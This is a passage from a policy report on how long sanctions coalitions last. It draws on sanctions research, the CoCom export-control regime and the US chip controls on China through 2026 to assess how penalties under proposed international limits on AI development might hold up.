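For capitulation, *e*^*b* replaces *e*^*a* in the numerator. For example, if the compliance score is −2 and the capitulation score is −3, the chance of compliance is 11.4% and the chance of capitulation is 4.2%. If a coup in the target raises the compliance score to −1, the chance of compliance rises to 26% and the chance of capitulation falls to 3.5%.

Caetano and colleagues confirmed that political volatility, which they measured by the number of coups, makes compliance more likely. Higher income per person made senders less likely to capitulate but made no difference to compliance, whereas Attia and colleagues had found that poor economic health did. Caetano and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the studies cover different senders and periods and include different variables.

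It is also unclear what causes what. Felbermayr and colleagues cite research showing that sanctions slow economic growth and reduce political stability, so a weak economy may be a sign that the sanctions are working rather than a condition that preceded them. Senders also often respond to coups by imposing sanctions and demanding a return to elected government, but some military rulers would have held elections anyway.

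*On the Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* gives conflicting results on how democracy in the target affects capitulation by senders. Its abstract reports that senders are more likely to capitulate to more democratic targets, and Felbermayr and colleagues repeat this in their review, but its results section reports that they are less likely to. Both the abstract and the results section report that democratic targets are more likely to comply.

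The outcome also depended on the sanction's purpose and type. Targets were more likely to comply with sanctions meant to promote democracy, and less likely to comply with those meant to change the regime or stop terrorism. Senders were most likely to capitulate when the sanctions concerned human rights. Financial sanctions produced compliance more often than trade sanctions did. Travel and trade sanctions were the types most likely to end in the sender's capitulation.

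Felbermayr and colleagues, by contrast, describe both financial and travel sanctions as less likely to be lifted, perhaps because they burden the sender so little. Some of the disagreement may be due to censoring, since these types have become much more common in recent years and many are still in force only because they are new.

American sanctions were less likely than others to end in either way. By 2018, 87 of the 152 that the United States imposed alone had ended (57%), compared with 42 of the EU's 53 (79%). The UN was the least likely to capitulate, as one would expect if a single permanent member of the Security Council can block the end of its sanctions.

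All these estimates assume the two risks are independent, which is questionable for sanctions. A target that expects the sender to give up soon has a reason to wait, and a sender that expects the target to yield soon has a reason to continue. An event that makes the sender more likely to give up may therefore also make the target less likely to comply, and the model could attribute that change to something else.

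### How many sanctions end, and how

Most sanctions end. By 2018, senders had lifted sanctions in more than 73% of the 399 cases in Attia and Grauvogel's dataset. But *The Termination of International Sanctions*, a summary of the project from GIGA, the German research institute where they worked, reports that less than a third of all cases end with the target complying completely. Even a full third would be 133 of the roughly 291 cases that ended, so targets complied completely in fewer than half of those.

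Caetano and colleagues' figures look much more favorable. By their count, 362 of the 539 sanctions they studied had ended, and 76% of those ended in compliance, or about half of all the sanctions. Their figures differ mainly because they count partial successes and negotiated settlements as compliance, and only outright failures as capitulation. If a sender drops most of its demands in return for a small concession, they still count the target as having complied.

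The definition of compliance affects the findings as well as the totals. In a competing-risks model, a factor that makes senders settle for less will appear to make targets more compliant if compliance is defined broadly, but may appear to make senders capitulate if it is defined narrowly.

The date sanctions end can be just as uncertain. The UN's sanctions on Libya lasted either seven years or more than eleven, depending on whether the count stops at their suspension or their formal end. Some endings are temporary. Grauvogel and Attia mention that the EU lifted measures against Fiji and Togo and later reimposed them for the same reasons. They argue that ending sanctions is often a gradual process that can stall or reverse, and that studies that treat it as a single event leave out much of what happens.

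### The hazard of losing a member

These models estimate when a measure ends, not when a coalition loses members. Attia and Grauvogel's dataset shows some departures because it treats each sender's sanctions as a separate case. In 2008, for example, the EU dropped its diplomatic sanctions on Cuba even though the United States wanted it to remain tough. Data organized this way would count the EU's departure as an ending and the American embargo as ongoing, but it would not show departures by individual EU members.

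Researchers could apply survival analysis to coalition members much as they do to sanctions. They would need a record for each member in each year, including the date it left or openly stopped enforcing. They could then estimate how a member's yearly risk of leaving depends on its trade with the target, a change in its government or the support of an international organization.

Models of when members leave a coalition would also have to include how many others had already left. Standard models assume that one member's departure doesn't affect the others, which would be false in a cascade. If Drezner is right about cascades, the hazard, or the rate at which remaining members leave, should jump after each departure, but by less in coalitions with a mandate. A falling hazard would again be ambiguous, because the least committed members leave first and those that remain may have been reliable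 from the start.

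## Technology export controls from CoCom to AI chips

Governments usually restrict exports of a technology to keep a rival from gaining a capability. Limits on AI development would have much the same purpose, so coalitions that have denied technology to a rival are their closest precedent.

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) restricted Western sales of strategic goods to communist states. The United States and its allies set it up in 1949 and dissolved it on 31 March 1994, when it had 17 members: Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland.

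### Lists, vetoes and exceptions

*Economic Containment*, by the political scientist Michael Mastanduno, examines how Western governments cooperated effectively on these controls through CoCom, a committee that was not based on a treaty. Officials met privately in Paris, and each government carried out the committee's decisions through its own export licenses. The informality probably helped to keep members in, because some governments would have faced opposition at home or conflicts with their own laws if their obligations had been formal and public.

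CoCom kept three lists, covering weapons, nuclear items and "dual-use" industrial goods such as computers and machine tools, which have both civilian and military uses. A company that wanted to sell a sensitive item from the industrial list went through three steps:

1. The company applied to its own government for a license.
2. If that government approved of the sale, it asked the committee for an exception.
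3. Every other member could block the exception by objecting.

Changes to the lists also needed unanimity. Exceptions made this rigid system tolerable, since a government could accept a longer list than it wanted and still hope to sell particular items on it. But exceptions could also undermine the controls. During the détente of the 1970s, the United States asked for more exceptions than any other member, which weakened its case when it told the others to sell less. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, it opposed nearly all exceptions for the Soviet Union until 1989.

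CoCom's members argued about the scope of the controls from the start. American officials often wanted to hold back the Soviet economy as a whole, while Western European governments, which traded more with the East, preferred to ban only goods of clear military value. The United States had great leverage at first. Its military and economic aid to Western Europe was almost $6.3 billion in 1949, and a 1951 law provided for cutting off aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. Presidents granted waivers instead of cutting off aid. Aid fell sharply after 1955 as Western Europe's trade with the East grew, and the members cut the control lists substantially in 1954 and again in 1958.

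During the Korean War, CoCom's members adopted stricter controls on China than on the Soviet Union, a gap known as the China differential. Britain thought the extra controls were pointless because China could get the same goods through the Soviet Union, and in May 1957 it announced that it would drop them. Most of the other members soon followed, though CoCom's other controls survived and the United States kept its near-total embargo on China until 1971. The sequence looks like one of Drezner's cascades, but several governments already shared Britain's view and may only have been waiting for someone else to go first.

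### Toshiba and Kongsberg

In October 1980 the KGB told an executive of Wako Koeki, a Japanese trading company, that it was looking for a machine to make propellers for large ships. Wako put the Soviet buyers in touch with Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba. Toshiba Machine described the goods to Japanese officials as a simpler model that CoCom did not restrict, and in 1982 and 1983 it shipped four large milling machines that could shape a propeller along nine axes. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the computer controls.

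Kazuo Kumagai, who worked for Wako, reported the sale to CoCom in late 1985. Toshiba Machine denied it, and the Japanese government took no serious action until heavy American pressure led it to act in 1987. The police then arrested two of the company's executives. Congress barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm from the American market for three years, and Japan raised its penalties and hired more license examiners. American officials said the machines had helped make Soviet submarines quieter. How much they helped is disputed, because the submarines had been getting quieter before the machines arrived.

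This was sanctions busting by firms, since neither government had decided to leave CoCom. But CoCom had no inspectors and relied on each member to police companies whose exports that member also wanted to promote. The United States could punish the firms because they needed the American market, and that leverage probably did more than CoCom to improve enforcement in Japan.

### Why CoCom lasted, and what replaced it

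CoCom's members shared an enemy whose army stood in the middle of Europe, and most of them depended on the United States for their defense. A government that broke openly with CoCom would have put that protection at risk. The members also shortened the lists of controlled goods when they could not agree on them, so the controls that survived were mostly ones that every government could accept. These explanations are hard to separate. The committee closed less than three years after the Soviet Union dissolved, which suggests that the common enemy was essential, but the controls had also survived a decade of détente.

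How long CoCom lasted depends partly on which element of the sanction one counts. Its membership was extremely stable, but its legal restrictions shrank and grew several times, and its enforcement was often poor.

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996. It covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods and isn't aimed at any particular country. Its 42 members include Russia. Members still set the control lists by consensus, but each decides for itself what to license, and none can veto another's sale. They tell one another about some of the licenses they refuse.

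The move from CoCom to the Wassenaar Arrangement weakened export controls in two ways. Members can no longer veto one another's exports, so a government that refuses a sale can lose the business to another member. Consensus is also harder to reach in a larger and more divided group. If each member independently had a 95% chance of accepting a proposed change to the control lists, all 17 members of CoCom would accept it 42% of the time, but all 42 members of Wassenaar would do so only 12% of the time. Allies tend to agree with one another, so the real chance in CoCom was probably higher. Russia, as a Wassenaar member, can block any change, and since 2022 the United States and its partners have introduced several new technology controls outside the arrangement.

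### Chip controls from October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. It acted alone and pressed its allies to follow. The Netherlands and Japan mattered most because they and the United States make most of the world's advanced chipmaking equipment.

The first chip rule required a license for chips that had a total processing performance, or TPP, of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, kept selling to China legally by slowing the links between its processors while keeping the processors fast. In October 2023 the Commerce Department removed the link-speed threshold.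 Nvidia then designed a slower chip for China, the H20, with fast memory that made it useful for running trained models.

Japan began requiring licenses for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print circuits onto chips. ASML had never shipped its most advanced machines to China, and in 2023 the Dutch government also limited exports of some older ones (Stanciuc 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Neither government named China in its rules. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands form an ad hoc coalition with no common list and no committee that reviews sales.

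China retaliated with controls on materials. In August 2023 it began requiring export licenses for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, and in December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States. In 2025 it restricted rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets in cars, weapons and many other products. China refines most of the world's supply, which gives it far more leverage over the United States than the Soviet Union had over CoCom. In a trade truce that autumn, China suspended its newest rare-earth controls and the United States suspended some of its own export rules.

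### Loosening and tightening in Washington

Under both President Biden and President Trump the United States tightened the controls, but most of the loosening came from Washington too:

| Date | American decision | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Restricts fast chips with slow links | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips | Tighter |
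| April 2025 | Requires licenses for the H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | Agrees to license the H20 | Looser |
| January 2026 | Begins to review sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, case by case | Looser |
| November 2026 | Restricts remote access to chips held in other countries | Tighter |

The law firm Morrison Foerster attributes the May 2025 reversal to protests from industry and American allies. Its *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the controls since 2022 as expanding "in fits and starts".

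After a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, Trump announced that he would allow sales of H200 chips to China. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington approved ten Chinese buyers and imposed a 25% tariff on the chips, which pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan.

Beijing then did much of the restricting itself. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China. China let in the first deliveries in August under its own import licenses. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the buyers had to keep most of their American allowance,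 thought to be up to 100,000 chips each, outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November it disclosed that it had stopped shipping them, but gave no reason.

Reuters had reported earlier that month that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports. At an illustrative price of $24,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy only 100,000 chips, so either Nvidia had not yet booked most of those sales or the reported stockpile figure is too high.

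The rule of November 2026 addresses a different route, in which Chinese companies rent computing power from data centers abroad instead of importing chips. Since 19 November, a seller has needed a license to export advanced chips that it knows will go to a data center providing more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H200s. Data centers already above the limit have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the risk of diversion to China is higher, and formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

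The new rule came out of an argument within the administration over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict the company. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. The Commerce Department replied that it had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, took the unusual step of announcing in a press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the new rule (BIS, 2026).

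Congress may soon limit the president's discretion. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding three export-control bills to the annual defense bill, which was the last approval they needed to be included, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Neither chamber has yet passed the final package. Lawmakers quoted in *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (The Straits Times, 2026) said the bills were more likely to pass because of news in early November that Huang had a relationship with a former head of Megaspeed, whom American officials suspect of spying for China. Huang resigned soon afterwards and returned to the job 11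 days later with Trump's support.

China protested when the three bills first moved toward the defense package in July, as Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reports. The trade truce now runs to 10 January 2027, according to Open Magazine's *US-China Extend Trade Truce* (2026). American officials complain that China is delivering fewer rare earths than it promised. A summit on 19 November brought no new agreement on rare earths or technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

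### The Dutch objection

Another of the three bills, the MATCH Act, would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking equipment in China. If they refused, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment directly. The United States tried something similar during the 1982 pipeline dispute, and European governments ordered their firms to defy it.

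China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. The Dutch foreign ministry called measures that reach beyond American borders "unacceptable between partners". On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that he was working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop the bill. If it passes, his government will ask Washington not to enforce it and will consider countermeasures with the EU. This account of the Dutch position comes from *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), which cites Bloomberg and Reuters. It was published in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in the dispute, but Stanciuc's account is similar.

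The Dutch government has kept its own controls but objects to the United States setting them. Martin's argument about costs still applies. A partner has little reason to believe that the United States will punish it for selling to China while licensing Nvidia, the leading American chip company, to sell there. The AI Overwatch Act could make the threat more credible, because Nvidia, like ASML, would have to give up sales.

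### Do the chip controls hold?

The best evidence that the controls are limiting Chinese companies is how many of the restricted chips they want to buy. They would have little reason to order hundreds of thousands of an older American model if they had enough good chips at home. In July 2026 Beijing was considering letting them buy about 200,000 H200s, and *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) reports that this was less than half of what they had requested. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought that Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck".

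Estimates of supply are older but consistent with this. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 that year. Some industry analysts thought the number was several times higher, partly because Huawei had stockpiled parts made in Taiwan. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the capacity in the large AI computing clusters it could identify, and China about 15%. Its data cover only a fraction of the world's clusters, and Chinese companies have good reason to conceal theirs.

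China has still advanced despite the controls on equipment. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometer chip made in China, which the controls were supposed to prevent. By August 2026, according to James, domestic chips dominated the Chinese market. This is weaker evidence of progress than it seems, because both governments have kept foreign chips out, and a large share of an undersupplied market can still be a small number of chips. ASML's finance chief argues that further limits would only make Chinese rivals build their own machines faster. He has an interest in saying so, but Russia's neighbors may have responded similarly to Russian pressure by finding other suppliers.

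Smugglers also get chips past the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that they brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because outsiders know little about the trade.

The controls have had a less obvious effect on Chinese models. Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. Supporters of the controls can argue that the gap would have closed without them, while critics can argue that seven months is too little to justify such a large effort. Nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have done with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips. The controls probably restrict how widely Chinese companies can develop and deploy AI more than they restrict the quality of the best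 models. A company can concentrate its scarce chips on training one excellent model but have too few left to run many experiments or serve hundreds of millions of users.

### When the primary sender wavers

The chip controls have eroded mainly because the United States, the lead sender, has reversed its own policy several times. The Dutch and Japanese restrictions of 2023 are still in place, although theories of coalition decay mostly predict that problems will come from secondary senders like these.

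Legal sales could supply China with far more chips than smuggling does. If each of the ten approved buyers was allowed 100,000 H200s, the United States had agreed to let Chinese companies buy up to 1 million chips, about seven times the median estimate of the number smuggled in 2024. China received far fewer because its own government limited imports, which Reuters attributes to Beijing's wish to depend less on American technology. The American reversals gave Beijing another reason for caution, since the United States had changed its rules every few months and might change them again.

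American loosening has not yet led the partners to leave, but this is a weak test of whether it would, because the United States relaxed its controls on chips, while the partners control equipment. ASML loses no sales to a competitor when Nvidia sells China an H200, whereas during the 1980 grain embargo Canada and Australia could see other exporters taking over the trade. A better test would be if Washington let American equipment makers sell China machines that it was still asking Dutch and Japanese companies to withhold.

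China also bargains directly with the United States, the primary sender. If it can offer rare earths in return for chips, it does not need to induce a reluctant member to leave the coalition. Once the controls are part of a trade negotiation, the target has a reason to retaliate, because retaliation may win some relief. CoCom's members never faced that problem on this scale, since the Soviet Union supplied little that they could not buy elsewhere.

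A primary sender can tighten its rules again, as the United States did in CoCom after détente and with the new rule on remote access. But a lapse in technology controls is harder to reverse than a lapse in a grain embargo, because the target keeps the technology it has already received. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained the model that made it famous on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, fast chips with slowed connections to other chips, which American rules had allowed China to buy for a year. The model came out in December 2024, 14 months after the United States banned further sales.

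## Which durability factors would apply to limits on AI development

No international agreement yet limits how capable AI systems may become. Researchers have proposed several, but much of their work is about detecting violations rather than punishing them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), for example, excludes enforcement. Opinio Juris' *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (2025) calls the discussion of enforcement vital but "only just emerging".

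### Three proposals and their penalties

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a complete draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. It aims to prevent the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely. The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs). According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took more than ten times as many. Owners would have to keep any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a monitored facility. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement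 by consensus.

If the council found a violation, it could order extra monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. Any member with credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence could also act alone against a government, whether or not that government had joined the agreement. Except in emergencies, the member would first try trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, it could sabotage data centers with cyberattacks or bomb them, and the other members would promise not to retaliate if the action was measured.

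Scher and colleagues value the consensus rule because it prevents the United States or China from weakening the agreement alone. But it also means that each could block a finding against itself. The council could call for sanctions on Brazil or Britain but not, in practice, on the two governments most able to break the agreement. The rule would also protect an accuser, because although the council has to review every attack, a member that had bombed a data center could block a finding that it had gone too far.

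Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an agreement signed by the NATO countries and China to cap training compute. It would last five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for raising the cap. If members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years. Finke does not specify penalties, but violations might lead to sanctions or to the Security Council, as they do under other treaties. Governments might instead hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and shut it down by withholding them. Finke assumes that no such keys exist, so the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

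*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) relies more on hardware. A violator could lose the licenses its chips need to run, its chips could deactivate themselves, or other governments could restrict trade with it.

Governments are a long way from adopting any of these penalties. MIRI does not expect them to accept its draft directly and sketches a gradual path that includes secure communication channels between American and Chinese officials. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and planned a dialogue on AI for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). At their November summit, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military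 AI*). These agreements do not restrict the development of more capable systems.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants slower development but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, favors coordinating with China on safety while keeping the export controls on chips. Keeping the controls would leave the United States with one fewer penalty to deter China from breaking a later agreement, because China would face them whether it complied or not. To use them as leverage, the United States would have to tighten them or offer to lift them.

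### Eight factors

No international limits on AI development exist, so nobody can test the theories of durability on them. The last column of this table is therefore this report's inference from the sanctions research and the texts of the proposals, not a finding of either.

| Factor | Effect on sanctions | Strength of the evidence | Would it apply to AI limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict expectations | Senders act more readily, and targets may concede less | Moderate for senders, weak for targets | Yes, between the United States and China |
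| Institutional support | Makes success more likely and may prevent backsliding | Moderate, but the cause is uncertain | Mostly against smaller states |
| Renewal defaults | Sanctions last longer if ending them takes a vote | Strong, but from few cases | Yes, though a fixed compute limit weakens anyway |
| Monitoring | Accompanies longer sanctions | Weak as to cause | Yes, and it matters more |
| Cost to senders | Can attract partners but strains enforcement | Moderate for recruitment, weak for duration | Yes, and costs could be much higher |
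| Leadership change | Can end sanctions | Moderate, but studies disagree about where | Yes |
| Number of essential members | Each one is another point of failure | Weak, because few records show who leaves | Yes, though the number is small |
| Target's ability to substitute | Weakens the economic effect | Strong for trade, weak for concessions | Slowly for new chips, but existing chips are enough for a violation |

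### Rivalry and institutions

The United States and China expect many more disputes with each other. In Drezner's model, each would therefore be quick to sanction the other and slow to concede when sanctioned. Sanctions between them could last for years without stopping a violation of limits on AI development.

Concessions could be easier under AI limits because a government that shuts down a forbidden training project gives nothing to the sender. In the simplified version of the model, a rival counted a deadlock as a loss of $26 billion but would concede at most $5.2 billion, because the sender gained whatever the rival gave up. A rival that shuts down a project falls behind by the project's value instead of by twice that value, so it would give up a project worth as much as $8.7 billion (26 ÷ 3). If the rival came to believe that the project endangered its own people, the project would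 also be worth less to it.

The Security Council cannot mandate sanctions on the United States or China, since each has a veto. It could mandate them against a smaller country, and the two powers might vote together, as they did on North Korea. A new body like the one Scher and colleagues propose could also endorse sanctions, but governments would have less to lose by defying it than by defying an organization they already need for other purposes. The United States has also become less willing to work through international organizations. Mertens points out that it has blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body since 2019 and announced in 2025 that it would withdraw from the World Health Organization and UNESCO.

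### Limits that weaken by default

Finke's agreement lapses unless all its members agree to continue it, so one government could end it, as Russia ended the UN sanctions on Mali. Finke suggests that a subset of members could decide instead if unanimity looked unlikely. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement has no end date.

But even a permanent compute limit can lose its effect. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, two years after the limit was set, a training run at the limit would produce a system that initially required nine times as much computation, and after five years, 243 times as much. To keep the achievable capability steady, the council would have to keep lowering the limit, and either member could refuse. The director-general of the agreement's technical body could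 lower it in an emergency, but the change would expire after 30 days without the council's approval.

To prevent this erosion, the draft would ban research into more efficient training methods. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that small research projects would be hard to find, because some might need only a few people and ordinary computers.

Both proposals also let members leave. Finke sets the notice period at four months because the fastest-built frontier data center took about that long to construct. A longer period could let a country outside the agreement catch up before members were free to respond. Scher and colleagues require 12 months' notice, during which the departing government must give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. A government that leaves to race ahead would have a strong reason to ignore that requirement, so the clause needs penalties of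 its own.

### Finding a violation

Monitoring may help sanctions last, but sanctions on North Korea remain in place even though the UN body that monitored them no longer exists. Limits on AI would depend more heavily on monitoring, because a government could hide a training run, unlike an invasion or a coup, and other governments cannot punish a violation they have not found.

Violations would be easier to detect than if AI development required only software, because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips. Under the MIRI draft, a government has 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site, but the council must first approve the inspection by consensus. The United States and China could therefore each block inspections of its own sites, and they would rely largely on their intelligence services for evidence against each other.

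If a country were accused of breaking limits on AI development, the accuser might be unable to publish its evidence without exposing its sources. Governments that wanted to keep trading could then say that the case was unproven, which could make it harder to recruit sanctions partners.

### Costs and leaders

A government that enforced an AI limit would give up trade with the violator and might face countersanctions, which China could impose by restricting rare earth exports. It would also hold back its own AI developers while the violator's developers moved ahead.

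When a country violates a limit on AI development, another government's easiest response might be to stop observing the limit too. This would remove its disadvantage against the violator without sacrificing any trade, but it would end the agreement. Governments that impose sanctions over a coup or an invasion have no comparable alternative. The danger is greatest if the violator is close to the frontier of AI development, since a government could more easily tolerate a violation by a country several years behind.

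A five-year agreement would span at least one American presidential election, and a 20-year agreement would span five. A new president whose supporters wanted faster development could abandon the agreement, especially if it rested on an executive order. Leaders change less often in China, but McGillivray and Stam found that leadership changes mattered most in nondemocratic states. Policy can also reverse without a new leader, as it did with the chip controls.

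### How many suppliers must stay

Suppose that a coalition punishes a violator by cutting off advanced chips and the machines that make them. The essential suppliers might be the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. As an illustration, assume that the penalty works only while all of them take part, and that each leaves independently with a hazard of 0.05, or about 5% a year. The chance that *n* suppliers all remain after *t* years is then:

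*e*^(−0.05*nt*)

The probability that every supplier is still in the coalition after five years is 0.29 with five suppliers and 0.47 with three. In both cases the coalition is more likely than not to lose at least one member, even though each is quite reliable.

| Chance that all remain after five years | Three suppliers | Five suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard of 0.05 each | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Institutional support halves the hazard | 0.69 | 0.54 |
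| Fear that others will leave doubles the hazard | 0.22 | 0.08 |

If institutional support halved the hazard, five suppliers with support would be slightly more likely to stay together than three without it. No study has measured that effect, and the 5% is also hypothetical. Japan and the Netherlands have kept their controls on chipmaking equipment since 2023, but two governments over about three years provide too little data for an estimate.

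Contagion after a departure makes the damage harder to repair, but it does not change the 0.29 probability that all five essential suppliers stay, because one has already left by then. If the other four do not react, the probability that they all stay for another year is 0.82, which would give the coalition time to win back the fifth. If the departure raises each one's hazard tenfold to 0.5, that probability falls to 0.14. Contagion affects the 0.29 figure only if governments leave because they expect others to, as in the last row of the table.

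Departures may not be independent, either. If all five governments responded only to the same events, such as an American decision to resume sales, they would leave together, and the chance that all remained would be 0.78, the same as for one supplier alone. The coalition's survival would then depend almost entirely on the primary sender.

### When the main senders are the main suspects

Sanctions research mostly concerns strong senders and weaker targets. MIRI notes that the United States and China lead the world in AI by a substantial margin. They are therefore the governments most able to break a limit, and their support matters most for punishing anyone else who breaks it.

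The prospect of sanctions would deter China from breaking the agreement more than it would deter the United States. The United States could try to lead a coalition against China much like the present one on chips, whereas China would have to recruit partners against a country that Japan, South Korea and most of Europe rely on for their defense, and few of them would be likely to join. A Chinese government that saw this would have less reason to sign.

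The sanctions evidence applies best if the United States and China are on the same side and a third country violates the limits. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by those two powers to attract nearly every other state. They also acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear program after the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### How fast a violation could matter

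An H100 can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, 1,000 H100s would reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 23 days, and 100,000 could do 100 times as much training in the same period. By comparison, the League of Nations took about six weeks to put its main sanctions into effect after Italy openly invaded Ethiopia in 1935.

A ban on new chips would not stop a violator from training AI on chips it already owned. Scher and colleagues recognize this weakness and estimate that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They propose keeping existing chips in monitored use instead, so that people can continue to benefit from today's AI.

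Sanctions would therefore have to work mainly as a deterrent, so their effect would depend on how long a government considering a violation expects them to last. If the violation is worth $50 billion to the government and sanctions would cost it $10 billion a year, it will comply only if it expects them to last more than five years.

But senders would have trouble making such a threat believable. Once the violator had its new system, sanctions would reduce the senders' trade every year without undoing the violation. The senders could still have reasons to continue, such as deterring others or slowing the violator's next project, but a government planning a violation might expect them to lift the sanctions early.

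### Compliance after the fact

Libya could satisfy the Security Council by handing over two suspects. A government that has trained a forbidden model can shut down the project, but its researchers keep what they learned, and someone can copy the model onto ordinary storage devices. Other governments would find it very hard to verify that every copy was gone.

Under the MIRI draft, any attack or sabotage ends once the coalition certifies that the forbidden activity has stopped, or once the violator verifiably surrenders or destroys the relevant hardware. Clear terms like these tend to accompany shorter sanctions. But they may not satisfy senders worried about a hidden model, and the violator would then have little reason to comply.

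A successful violation also makes enforcement harder. Scher and colleagues write that once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control how people run AI systems as well as how they train them, which would be more intrusive. Sanctions would then have to constrain the target instead of coercing it, and last as long as the model remained dangerous.

### Reasons to expect greater durability

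The best argument that penalties on AI could last longer than most sanctions is that supply is concentrated. Drezner cites research that found a sender must control more than half of the capacity to produce an easily replaceable good before it can worsen the target's terms of trade. Few countries control that much, and those that do don't keep it for long. MIRI notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips and that TSMC in Taiwan makes them on machines that only ASML produces. A small coalition could therefore limit a violator's growth for years, even if it could not stop the first violation. The main threat to this advantage is China's own chip industry, which has already weakened it.

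Hardware penalties could go further, because they would also affect chips that the violator already had. Scher and colleagues mention chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their approval, though they leave this out of their main draft. This would work like a reverse veto, because if a chip needed keys from five governments, any one of them could keep the penalty in force by withholding its key. With the same hazard of 0.05, the chance that a given government had stopped enforcing after five years would be 22%. The chance that all five had stopped would be 0.22^5, or about 0.05%.

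That figure assumes that the governments decide independently and that the locks work. Scher and colleagues warn that remote checks on chips are at an early stage and that owners could avoid them, for instance by not updating their chips' software. Governments might also refuse to run their economies on chips that a rival could switch off.

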